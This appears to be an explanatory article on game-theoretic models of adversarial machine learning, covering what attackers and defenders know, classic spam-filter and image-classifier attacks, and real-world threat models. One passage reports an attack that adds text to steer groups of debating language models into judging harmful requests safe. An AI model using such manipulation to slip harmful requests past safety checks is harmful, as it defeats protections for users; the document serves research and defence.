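# What attackers and defenders know, see and learn in adversarial learning games

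## What is an information structure in a game between an attacker and a learner?

Adversarial learning is the part of machine learning that deals with systems under attack. Examples include a spam filter facing senders who reword their messages to get through, a malware detector facing programs written to look harmless, and a language model facing users who try to persuade it to break its rules. The defender, often called the learner in the literature, trains and runs the system. The attacker wants the system to fail in a way that benefits the attacker. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so researchers often model the situation with game theory, the mathematical study of such choices.

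These models differ a good deal in how much they let each party know. In one, the attacker has a copy of the filter with every parameter; in another, it can only send messages and see which ones arrive. The *information structure* of a game is the part of its rules that says what each player knows at the start and what it observes before each move. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, separate it from everything else in the game. Their "basic game" lists the actions, the payoffs and the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and the information structure consists of the signals that the players receive. An analyst can then hold the basic game fixed, change only the signals, and see what happens. (Their signals concern an unknown state of the world. The wider definition used here also takes in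 what players see of each other's moves, since attacks on learned systems often turn on that.)

### The two-target game

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and payoffs, which are numbers saying how good each outcome is for each player. One small example will do for most of what follows. An attacker picks one of two targets, A or B. Target A is worth 2 to it and target B is worth 1. The defender can guard only one of them, and an attack on a guarded target yields 0. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. The attacker's gains are then:

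| | Attacker picks A | Attacker picks B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards B | 2 | 0 |

Each of the defender's payoffs is the negative of the attacker's, so the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. This is called a zero-sum game. Suppose both players know the table and choose at the same time.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If each player has to settle on one action, no cell of the table is an equilibrium. When the defender guards A, the attacker does better by attacking B. The defender would then rather guard B, which would lead the attacker to switch to A, and the cycle repeats. Players can instead randomise by using mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over their actions. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that every game with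 finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Let the defender guard A with probability p. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, so it brings the attacker 2(1 − p) on average. An attack on B succeeds when the guard is at A and brings 1 × p. The attacker will take whichever is larger, and the defender wants that larger number to be as small as possible. As p rises the first falls and the second climbs, so the best point for the defender is where they cross:

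2(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 2/3.

The defender guards A two times in three, and the attacker gains 2/3 on average whichever target it picks. Simpler policies are worse for the defender. If the defender tosses a fair coin, the attacker always attacks A and gains 1 on average. The attacker also gains 1 if the defender always guards A, by always attacking B.

If the attacker picks A with probability q, it gains 1 − q on average against a defender at A and 2q against a defender at B. These are equal at q = 1/3, so the attacker chooses B, the less valuable target, two times in three, because the defender guards A more often. This guarantees the attacker an average of 2/3 whatever the defender does. The most the attacker can guarantee itself and the least the defender can hold it to are equal, and by the minimax theorem this is true in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

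In this equilibrium, the target of an attack is unguarded with probability 5/9 (1/3 × 1/3 for A plus 2/3 × 2/3 for B). This attack success rate differs from the average gain of 2/3 because a hit on A counts double. Tests of learned systems usually report a success rate, which doesn't measure how much each success was worth.

Now keep the table and change only what the players see. If the attacker can see where the guard stands before it picks, it always hits the open target, the defender can do no better than to stand at A, and the attacker gains 1. If instead the defender sees which target the attacker has picked before placing the guard, the attacker gains 0. The same payoffs have produced 0, 2/3 and 1. (Seeing where the guard stands today is more than knowing the probabilities with which the defender places it. The second kind of knowledge belongs to games of commitment, in which one player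 fixes a strategy and the other observes it and responds.)

### Unknown payoffs, unseen moves, further rounds

Three features of a game are easy to run together, partly because two of their names are nearly the same.

*Incomplete information* means that some player does not know part of the rules, most often the other player's payoffs. For example, a defender may not know whether the attacker cares more about A or B. *Imperfect information* means that some player does not see a move that has already happened, including moves made by chance. The two-target game with simultaneous choice has complete but imperfect information, because both players know the whole table but neither sees the other's choice. Poker does too, because everyone at the table can know the rules and payoffs but cannot see all the cards. Chess has complete and perfect information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete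 Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, ties the first term to knowledge of the rules and the second to knowledge of earlier moves, and warns in a footnote against confusing them. In many security problems, the defender has imperfect information about the state of its own system, such as which machines an intruder already controls.

Separately from these features, a game can be one-shot or repeated. In a *one-shot* game the players play a single round, which may still contain several moves, as when a defender publishes a filter and an attacker then studies it. In a *repeated* game they play more than one round and can base their choices on what happened in earlier rounds, as an opponent must do to adapt. Repetition can also change what the players know. A defender who watches an attacker go for B in ten consecutive rounds learns something about what that attacker wants, so information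 that was incomplete in the first round may be nearly complete by the eleventh.

In the literature, a phrase like "an attacker with full knowledge" can refer to different kinds of knowledge. The attacker may know how much the defender loses from each kind of error, the parameters of the filter now in use, or how the defender reacted to earlier attacks. An attacker can know any one of these without the others.

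### Types, priors and common knowledge

Games with incomplete information looked intractable for a long time. If the defender does not know the attacker's payoffs, its best choice depends on what it believes they are. The attacker's best choice then depends on what it thinks the defender believes, the defender's best choice depends on what it thinks the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Harsanyi blamed this infinite regress for the slow progress of the theory before him.

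He solved this by adding a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a *type* for each player, which consists of its private characteristics, such as its payoffs, its resources and what it knows about the other player. Each player learns its own type but not the other's. Both know the probabilities of the lottery, which are called the *prior*. The players now know all the rules of the game, and the only thing hidden from each is the draw of the other's type. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information, which can be analyzed with the ordinary tools. A strategy now specifies what a player will do for each type it might have. An equilibrium in such strategies is called a Bayesian equilibrium, because each player uses Bayes' rule to work out its beliefs from the prior and its own type.

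A version of the two-target game shows how the regress disappears. Suppose half of all attackers value A at 2 and B at 1, and the other half value them the other way round. The defender receives a tip about which kind it is facing, and the tip is right four times in five. The lottery has four outcomes:

| | Tip: "prefers A" | Tip: "prefers B" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker prefers A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
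| Attacker prefers B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A defender who gets the tip "prefers A" believes it with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. An attacker who prefers A does not see the tip, but it can calculate from its own row that the defender got the correct tip with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. The defender assigns the truth a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. This gives the attacker a belief about the defender's belief, and further layers of beliefs about beliefs can be calculated from the same four numbers.

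The same scheme covers uncertainty about which actions the other side can take. Harsanyi observed that an unavailable action is equivalent to an available one with a payoff so bad that the player would never choose it. A defender who does not know whether the attacker can tamper with training data can therefore model two possible types of attacker, one of which has a payoff for tampering so low that it would never do it.

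The device requires both players to know the prior, and in the usual reading the prior must be common knowledge. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines this for two people: both know the fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with diners who may have sauce on their faces and can see every face but their own. Suppose two of them are messy. Everyone can see at least one messy face, but nobody can infer whether her own is messy. The cook then announces that at least one person is messy, which makes a fact they all knew common knowledge. He says he will ring a bell until all the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner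 then reasons that if she were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring, so both wipe their faces at the second.

Similarly, suppose an attacker has stolen a copy of a spam filter and the defender has found out. If the attacker doesn't know this, the defender can quietly change the filter and catch messages built to beat the old one. If the discovery is common knowledge, the attacker will expect the change, and the defender can no longer surprise them. The defender knows of the theft in both cases, and only the attacker's knowledge about the defender differs.

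Assuming that opponents share a prior is demanding. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Harsanyi himself treated players whose beliefs fit no single prior as a separate case. It is hard to say how an anonymous attacker and a company's security team would have come to share a prior. Results that assume a shared prior are best read as describing what happens when each side has an accurate picture of the kinds of opponent it might meet.

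### Classifiers, inputs and training data

To model an attack on a learned system as a game, one has to specify the same elements. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) asks researchers to define an action space and a cost function for each side. The defender's action is usually to choose a classifier (a rule that assigns each input to a class such as "spam") or, if the system acts over time, a policy that says what to do in each situation. The attacker either chooses inputs to the finished system or alters the data used to train it. In the two-target game, for example, the defender could be tuning a fraud filter that can catch either of two schemes but not both.

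Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives the standard formulas. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with parameters θ on input x. The attacker may add a change δ to the input as long as the cost of the change, c(δ), stays within a budget ε. A defender who wants a robust model then solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ [ loss( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ], subject to c(δ) ≤ ε,

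where yᵢ is the correct answer for the i-th training example. In words: choose the parameters for which the total error is smallest when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

The formula contains an information structure, although no symbol represents it. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, while the defender must choose θ without seeing δ. The defender knows ε, and therefore the limit on δ. The game is zero-sum because the attacker maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises. Goodfellow notes that many papers leave the order of moves unstated, and that giving the attacker full access to the model means the defender moves first.

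Attacks on training data reverse the order of moves. The attacker first alters the data set, incurring some penalty, and the defender then trains on it. In Vorobeychik's formula for this case, the defender minimises its error on the data it has, as it would if it suspected no tampering.

Models often assume zero-sum payoffs for convenience. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a door with face recognition gains only if the system mistakes them for someone with access, whereas the defender wants to avoid every mistake. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, report the objection that a zero-sum model is therefore too pessimistic, and add that the minimax shortcut fails without the zero-sum assumption. The "attacker" also need not be malicious. Vorobeychik points out that a student who pays for test preparation to get past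 an admissions algorithm faces practically the same optimisation problem as a malware author. Work on such cases is known as strategic classification.

### The spam filter of 2004

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first systematic treatment of classification as a game of this kind. It studies a naive Bayes spam filter, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and blocks a message if the total score is too high. In the simplest scenario, the spammer can only add words. The spammer loses 1 point for each added word and gains 20 for each spam message that gets through, so adding more than about twenty words to a message is never worthwhile. The defender gains 1 point for each message it sorts correctly, loses 1 for each spam message it lets in, and loses 10 for each legitimate message it blocks (100 or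 1,000 in other runs). The game is not zero-sum, because blocking a legitimate message hurts the defender without benefiting the spammer.

They could not compute an equilibrium in general. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible classifiers, so ten features already give 2¹⁰²⁴ actions for the defender. They let the players respond to each other in turn instead. The defender trains on clean mail. The spammer, who knows the resulting filter exactly, finds the cheapest set of words that gets each message through. The defender, who knows the spammer's costs and method, then works out for each incoming message x′ which spam messages the spammer would have turned into precisely x′, and adds up their probabilities:

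P(x′ | spam, after the attack) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would change into x′.

On a set of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, with the penalty at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter that allowed for the attack missed 93. It blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Knowing the spammer's habits helped reduce these errors because a spammer seldom sends a message that the ordinary filter would catch, so a message that it would still flag is more likely to be legitimate. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead of adding new ones, allowing for the attack only partly restored the filter's performance, reducing the number of missed spam messages from 408 to 164.

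The drop from 481 to 93 depends heavily on what each side knows. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows all the other's costs and payoffs, but that the spammer believes the defender is unaware of the attack, while the defender predicts every change the spammer makes. The defender's awareness is therefore not common knowledge. As in the case of the stolen filter, the defender benefits from this, because a spammer who expected the correction would write different messages.

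They tried this to a limited extent by letting the game run on, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the filter's latest behaviour in every round. Play never settled, and the defender's average payoff swung between two values. Words that the spammer used as camouflage soon appeared in so much spam that the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, the filter came to treat them as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to using them.

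Later surveys describe the paper in ways that are hard to reconcile with its content. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, classify its game as simultaneous, though each player responds to a known strategy of the other. Dasgupta and Collins list it as a zero-sum game with tampered training data and equilibrium play on both sides, but the paper contradicts all three points. The first assumption that was criticized was the spammer's exact knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic and studied an attacker that has to learn about the classifier on its own.

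Labels such as "simultaneous" or "full information" are therefore a poor guide to what a study assumed. It is safer to put three questions to each one:

| Question | Two-target game, simultaneous choice | Dalvi and colleagues, single round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does each side know about the other's aims and systems? | The whole payoff table | All costs and payoffs; the spammer also knows the original filter, and thinks the defender unaware of it |
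| What does each side observe before it moves? | Nothing | The spammer sees the original filter; the defender sees incoming messages, but not which ones the spammer altered |
| Who adapts, and to what? | Nobody | The spammer to the original filter, then the defender to the spammer's method |

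## What does the attacker know about the model, and how much does it help?

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game had *white-box* access to the filter, meaning that it knew the model's parameters. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs. The current reference for this vocabulary is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For predictive systems such as classifiers, NIST sorts attacks into three classes by what the attacker knows:

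| Class | What the attacker knows |
| --- | --- |
| White-box | Everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture, the training settings and any defences |
| Gray-box | Something in between, such as the architecture without the parameters, or the parameters without the training data |
| Black-box | Little or nothing, though the attacker may be able to send queries |

NIST concedes that the white-box assumptions are very strong. It justifies them mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

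These classes are too coarse to tell one study from another. NIST calls an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data gray-box, while many research papers call the same attacker white-box. "Black-box" covers attackers who see a probability for every class, those who see only the winning class, and those who cannot query the system at all. A black-box attacker can also know a great deal about the model. In a well-known paper on robust image classifiers, Madry and colleagues test their network against what they call black-box attacks, some of which come from an independently trained copy of the same network. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, this attacker needs to know the architecture, the training data and the whole training procedure, which leaves little unknown except the parameters.

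### Putting knowledge in order

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") is a survey of attacks on image classifiers that use adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has crafted to make a model give a wrong answer. In place of the usual classes, Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe an attacker's knowledge as a set of *oracles*. An oracle is a source that the attacker can consult. It takes an input x and returns some information, and it can keep a count, such as the number of queries the attacker has left. There are four categories:

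| Category | What an oracle may reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The parameters; the exact architecture, or a list that includes it; a score for each class on any input the attacker sends; only the label of the winning class |
| Data | The training data; other data from the same distribution; unrelated data |
| Training | The whole training function, or a fact about it, such as which loss it minimises |
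| Defence | The defence and its settings; the defence without its settings; a list of possible defences |

Some of this information makes other information redundant. Oracle P *dominates* oracle Q if an efficient procedure f can compute Q's answer from P's answer:

f(P(x)) = Q(x) for every input x.

Parameters are at least as useful to an attacker as scores, and scores are at least as useful as labels. An attacker who has the parameters can run the model privately to get the scores, and the label is just the class with the highest score. The label does not determine the scores, since (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) both give the label of the first class. Scores do determine the parameters if the model is linear. With a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, for example, three suitable queries give three equations, which are enough to solve for w₁, w₂ and b. For a nonlinear model, infinitely many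 sets of parameters may fit any finite number of answers, so an attacker can build an approximate copy but cannot be sure of recovering the model exactly.

Knowing the exact architecture is at least as useful to an attacker as having a list of candidates, and a short list is at least as useful as a longer one that includes all the same candidates.

In many pairs of oracles, neither dominates the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw their diagrams only within each category, but their definition also applies across categories. For example, an attacker with the training data and an attacker with label queries are incomparable, so neither is closer to white-box. The training data alone do not determine how the model will label a new image, since that also depends on the architecture, the training function and randomness during training. Conversely, a finite number of labels does not reveal the training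 images. An attacker with both the data and the queries has a combined oracle that dominates either one alone.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its labels and run any attack that needs only labels. The attacker's best attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best label-only attack, provided the defender does not change its behaviour because of what the attacker knows. We can't infer the size of the difference from this argument alone.

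The two-target game shows what a proper answer would look like. The defender guards A, worth 2, with probability 2/3 and B, worth 1, with probability 1/3. An attacker who knows only these probabilities gains 2/3 on average. Now suppose the attacker can probe the system for a report of the guard's position, which is correct with probability 0.8. The report is "A" with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The guard is then at A with probability 8/9, so the attacker's best choice is B, with an average gain of 8/9. When the report is "B", the guard is at B with probability 2/3, so the best choice is A, with an average gain of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. Overall, the attacker gains 0.6 × 8/9 + 0.4 × 4/3 = 16/15 on average. An attacker who knows the guard's exact position gains 1 when the guard is at A and 2 when the guard is at B, for an average of 4/3.

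| What the attacker knows about the guard | Average gain |
| --- | --- |
| The probabilities only | 0.67 |
| A report that is right four times in five | 1.07 |
| The exact position | 1.33 |

Exact knowledge dominates the report, because an attacker who knows the position could produce such a report by adding errors at random. The report is worth 0.40 to the attacker, and going from the report to exact knowledge is worth another 0.27. These differences measure the value of information because everything else in the game stayed the same, including the defender's strategy. In the earlier version with a visible guard, the attacker gained only 1 because the defender adjusted to being seen. (Some defenders reveal their classifier on purpose to the people it judges, which makes the game one of commitment.)

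### The attack as a game

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also write out an attack as a game between two parties. It uses a *distinguisher*, a detector that outputs 1 for inputs it takes to be adversarial and 0 for ordinary ones. The distinguisher stands for whatever might notice the attack, such as a person looking at the picture. In practice researchers usually replace it with a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. The game runs as follows:

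1. The defender trains the victim model M.
2. The attacker consults its oracles. In most attacks it also receives an ordinary image with its correct label. It gets D′, its own version of the defender's distinguisher D. By default the two are identical.
3. The attacker generates a candidate image and tests it on D′. If D′ flags the image, the attacker tries again, until a candidate passes or it runs out of new ones.
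4. If no candidate passes, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise the attacker submits the candidate, and the defender checks it with D. If D flags it, the attacker loses.
6. The defender classifies the image with M, along with any defence that operates at this stage. The attacker wins if the label is wrong. In a *targeted* attack, it wins only if the model gives the particular wrong label that the attacker wanted.

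The defender moves first and learns nothing about the attacker until the image arrives. The attacker needs to know about the model to create a candidate, and about the distinguisher to judge whether the candidate will pass. An attacker who knows every model parameter can still lose at step 5 by misjudging what a human reviewer would notice.

The attack success rate is the share of these games that the attacker wins. Fenaux and Kerschbaum object that it flatters attacks on poor models. If a classifier mislabels 24% of ordinary images, an attacker who changes nothing already "succeeds" 24% of the time. They propose a different score:

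score = (success rate under attack)² − (error rate on ordinary images)².

One attack in their survey had a success rate of 95.56% against a network that got 24.39% of ordinary images wrong, so its score is 0.9556² − 0.2439² = 0.854. Squaring gives more weight to gains at the top of the scale. A rise from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 to the score, while a rise from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. The right weighting depends on what the attacker wants.

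### Twenty papers on image classifiers

For their survey, Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mostly published from 2022 on, and kept 20 of them on grounds of quality and relevance. None of the papers gave the attacker information about a defence, which is mainly of use in defence-specific attacks. The most extensive results are for undefended models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

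| What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Labels for its queries | 99.49% |
| Scores for its queries | 98.5% |
| Parameters | 97.1% to 100% |
| No queries, only a substitute model | 19.14% to 93.48% |

(The survey's summary table gives 95.56% as the lowest figure with parameters. The detailed results give 98.56% for the same attack, and only that number fits the score printed next to it.)

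The bottom row covers *transfer* attacks. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, creates adversarial images against it, and sends them to the victim model, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

Only one attack in the comparison was tested on defended ImageNet models. With access to their parameters, it succeeded 68.5% of the time on average across five models. These models mislabelled 39% of ordinary images without any attack (undefended models mislabelled about 25%), so the attack added about 29 percentage points.

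We can't use the table to measure how much each kind of information helps an attacker. The attacker with labels did better than the attacker with scores, and better than some attackers with parameters. If these were the best possible attacks under equal conditions, the attackers with scores or parameters would have done at least as well as the one with labels.

The attacks were not tested under equal conditions. The label attack limited the overall size of the change to the image (the ℓ₂ norm), the score attack limited how many pixels could change (ℓ₀), and most of the others limited the largest change to any one pixel (ℓ∞). Budgets also differed between attacks that used the same norm. One transfer attack could change each pixel by up to 10/256 of the full range and another by up to 8/256, and a third paper does not state its budget. The victim models varied too. One transfer attack, with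 the same knowledge each time, succeeded 89.6% of the time against one network and 45.4% against another. Some papers did not report how often their networks failed on ordinary images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum had to take that number from other papers.

Attacks also differ in how well they use the information available to them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, two attacks with access to the same defended model's parameters succeeded 21.32% and 46.99% of the time. The better attack also used the training loss, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap. They think the weaker attack makes poor use of its information.

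Comparisons within a single paper are somewhat more informative, because the same team designed both attacks. Four of the ImageNet papers include one version that transfers from a substitute and one that uses the victim's parameters. As the ordering predicts, success was higher with the parameters in all four: 97.82% versus 93.48%, 100% versus 79.65%, 97.1% versus 72.4%, and 98.56% versus 19.14%. However, none of the four papers tested both versions on the same network, and the gains, from 4 to 79 points, vary too much to give a good estimate of the benefit.

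Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack reached 92.62% against undefended models, about 7 points below the best attack that had the model's parameters. They also found that most transfer attacks use the victim's training function to build the substitute, but that the papers don't list this as an assumption. These attackers therefore know a lot about how the defender made the model, even though they have no access to it. The evidence on which parts of this knowledge matter is weaker. An attack that had only unrelated data reached 47.19%, which they cite as the clearest sign that training data are critical. Elsewhere, they call this result unreliable because the victim was a custom-built network.

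### Knowing one member of a group

The survey's figures are now mostly of historical interest, since they describe attacks on image classifiers from a few years ago. A more recent experiment on language models varied what the attacker knew. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, attacked groups of models that debate a question before giving a joint answer. In the main task, the group had to decide whether a request was harmful or safe. Every request was harmful, and the attacker added text to make the group agree that it was safe.

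They compared two methods of choosing this text. The baseline uses only the model that the attacker has. Their own method, M-Spoiler, also simulates a debate between that model and a stubborn opponent. In the first two rows of the table, the attacker had prepared its text on Qwen2, a model that was not in the group.

| Models the attacker knew | Group | Baseline | M-Spoiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
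| None | Llama 3 and Vicuna | 0% | 4.16% |
| None | Llama 3 and Guanaco | 0% | 6.25% |
| Qwen2 | Qwen2 and Llama 3 | 72.91% | 96.52% |
| Qwen2 | Qwen2 and Llama 2 | 25.69% | 57.63% |
| All | Qwen2 and Qwen2 | 95.83% | 98.61% |
| All | Qwen2 and Llama 2 | 27.27% | 62.24% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks improve as the attacker gets more information, but the groups of models they tested changed along with the information. Only the pair of Qwen2 and Llama 2 was tested at two levels of attacker knowledge. M-Spoiler succeeded 57.63% of the time when the attacker knew only Qwen2 and 62.24% when it also knew Llama 2. The standard deviations over three runs were 5.46 and 4.05 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

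Much of the large jump in success between knowing no member and knowing one may come from the choice of partners. Vicuna and Guanaco seem to be hard to fool in these debates. When another experiment in the same paper paired each of them with Qwen2, which the attacker knew, M-Spoiler succeeded only 7.63% of the time with Vicuna and 15.27% with Guanaco. These rates are 3 and 9 points higher than those in the first two rows of the table, while the table alone suggests a gain of at least 50 points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Qwen2 replaces Llama 3.

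How much knowing one model helps the attacker also depends on the size of the group. When the attacker knew Qwen2 and all the other members were copies of Llama 3, M-Spoiler succeeded 96.52% of the time in a group of two, 64.58% in a group of three, 35.41% in a group of six and 9.41% in a group of 101. Groups of three or more decided by majority vote, so a single misled member had less influence as the group grew. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues kept the known model's share of the group at one third, and success rose from 57.5% with three members to 72.5% with fifteen.

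These tests used open models from 2023 and 2024, most with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. It is unclear how far the numbers carry over to the much larger systems now in use.

### Do such attackers exist?

All these experiments assume a certain kind of attacker and measure what it can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether any real attacker matches these assumptions. They argued that papers on defences against adversarial examples had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security problem. In the typical game, the attacker receives an image and may change it only slightly, often too little for a person to notice.

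Their example of a real attacker is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a system that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will put up with a cropped picture, or one filmed off a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. People make these large, obvious changes in practice, and a defence against imperceptible changes would not help against them.

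Gilmer and colleagues therefore distinguish several sets of inputs that an attacker might be free to use. The most restricted attackers can make only changes that no human could detect. Others may change anything as long as the content survives, as with the boxing match, or may submit any input that looks normal or still does its job, as malware must. The least restricted may submit any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply.

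Gilmer and colleagues also ask researchers to state what the attacker knows, how many queries it may send, who moves first and whether the game repeats. The order of moves matters because an attack procedure that ignores the victim model always produces the same distribution of inputs. A defender who moves second can collect samples from it and train a new model on them. If the procedure depends on the victim model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Carlini and Wagner broke many of the methods that researchers had proposed for detecting adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this cycle of proposing and breaking defenses.

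They exempt some of the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion from this criticism, and they accept that there are reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations. But the criticism applies to the success rates in *SoK*, because its comparison includes only attacks whose changes are supposed to be imperceptible. The oracle framework itself can represent any of these sets of inputs through its distinguisher.

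There is little evidence on what real attackers know. The best-known claim is the title of a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". A gradient shows how a model's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), this collaboration between industry and academia could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) credits Apruzzese and colleagues with a similar point, that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders cannot normally query such a detector, and that the most practical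 attacks are blind changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. If so, even the usual black-box assumption gives the attacker too much knowledge for this setting. This argument conveniently supports the paper's own case against resource-intensive defences.

Failing to find such an attacker is weaker evidence than it may seem, because we only know about incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The records are also hard to interpret. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It advises caution partly because academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, at times against production systems, and because some attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

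Whether attackers compute gradients may also matter less than the dispute suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the claim by modelling an attacker without gradients as one who conducts much the same search, but tries changes at random and keeps the best. This assumption about how attackers behave is not based on observations. If it is right, an attacker who lacks the parameters has to do more work but can still attack.

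*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports an anonymous survey in which 271 practitioners described who could access their training data, models and outputs. Outsiders could usually either query the model and see its outputs, or do neither. All six types of attack that the survey considered were relevant to some systems in practice. Even so, Grosse and colleagues judged research "too generous" to attackers, because it often assumes that attackers can alter more of the training data and send more queries than companies usually allow.

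The survey has two limitations. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and professional networks. The answers also cover only the access that companies grant and omit what an attacker might steal, and they acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger. Attackers may also have access that a company never granted if its system is built on a published model. Anyone can download the parameters of Qwen2 or Llama 3, so an attacker who knows which of these a company uses may have white-box access to the underlying model.

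NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they rely on interfaces open for normal use. The survey supports this for systems that outsiders can query, but it also suggests that the number of queries often limits an attacker. NIST's three classes don't distinguish an attacker with ten queries from one with a million. The oracles in *SoK* can count the queries an attacker has left, but *SoK* reports success rates of 99.49% and 98.5% for query attacks without such a count.

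## What changes when a player does not know what the other wants?

An attacker may know a lot about the victim model while the defender knows very little about the attacker. Someone who breaks into a company's network may want to steal card numbers or stop the production line, and the best defence depends on which.

Suppose there are two types of attacker in the two-target game. One values only target A, at 2, and the other values only target B, at 1. Each turns up half the time. A defender who knows the type guards the one target this attacker wants, so the attacker gains 0. A defender who does not know the type and guards A with probability p loses, on average,

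½ × 2(1 − p) + ½ × p = 1 − p/2.

The defender's average loss is smallest at p = 1, when the defender always guards A. This stops the first type of attacker but lets the second through, for an average loss of 1/2. Knowing the attacker's aim is therefore worth 1/2. The defender has no reason to randomise here, because each type attacks its one target whatever the defender does.

How much the defender gains from knowing the attacker's target depends on what it already believes. If it thinks the attacker wants A with probability μ, guarding A loses 1 − μ and guarding B loses 2μ, so it should guard A whenever μ is above 1/3. Its loss is highest at μ = 1/3, where it is 2/3. The same numbers appeared in the original game, where a single attacker chose A one time in three and gained 2/3. To the defender, a group of attackers in which one third always choose A and the rest always choose B looks the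 same as one attacker who randomises in those proportions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, find that an attacker who hides its intent does best when all its possible intents are equally likely, but in their model every intent is worth the same.

A clue about the attacker's aim helps only if it can change what the defender does. With the earlier tip, which is right four times in five, the defender guards A after "prefers A" and loses 0.2 on average, and guards B after "prefers B" and loses 0.4. Its overall average loss is 0.3, compared with 0.5 without the tip. A tip that is right three times in five doesn't help, because even after "prefers B" the defender thinks the attacker wants A with probability 0.4. This is above the 1/3 threshold for guarding A, so the defender guards A whatever the tip says.

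### Attacker or ordinary user?

Often the defender does not even know whether it is facing an attacker. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a defender who sees someone's behaviour and has to decide whether to flag that person. With probability p the person is an attacker, who chooses its behaviour v strategically. Otherwise it is an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a fixed distribution that both players know. The attacker's payoff is

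R(v) − c_d if flagged, and R(v) if not,

where R(v) is the reward from behaving in way v and c_d is the cost of detection. The defender loses what the attacker gains, and also pays c_fa for each ordinary user it flags. Both choose at the same time.

The table shows a small case with three levels of activity. One person in five is an attacker. An attacker loses 4 if detected, and the defender loses 2 for a false alarm. The last two columns give the equilibrium.

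| Activity | Reward to attacker | Share of ordinary users | Share of attackers | Probability of a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| High | 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

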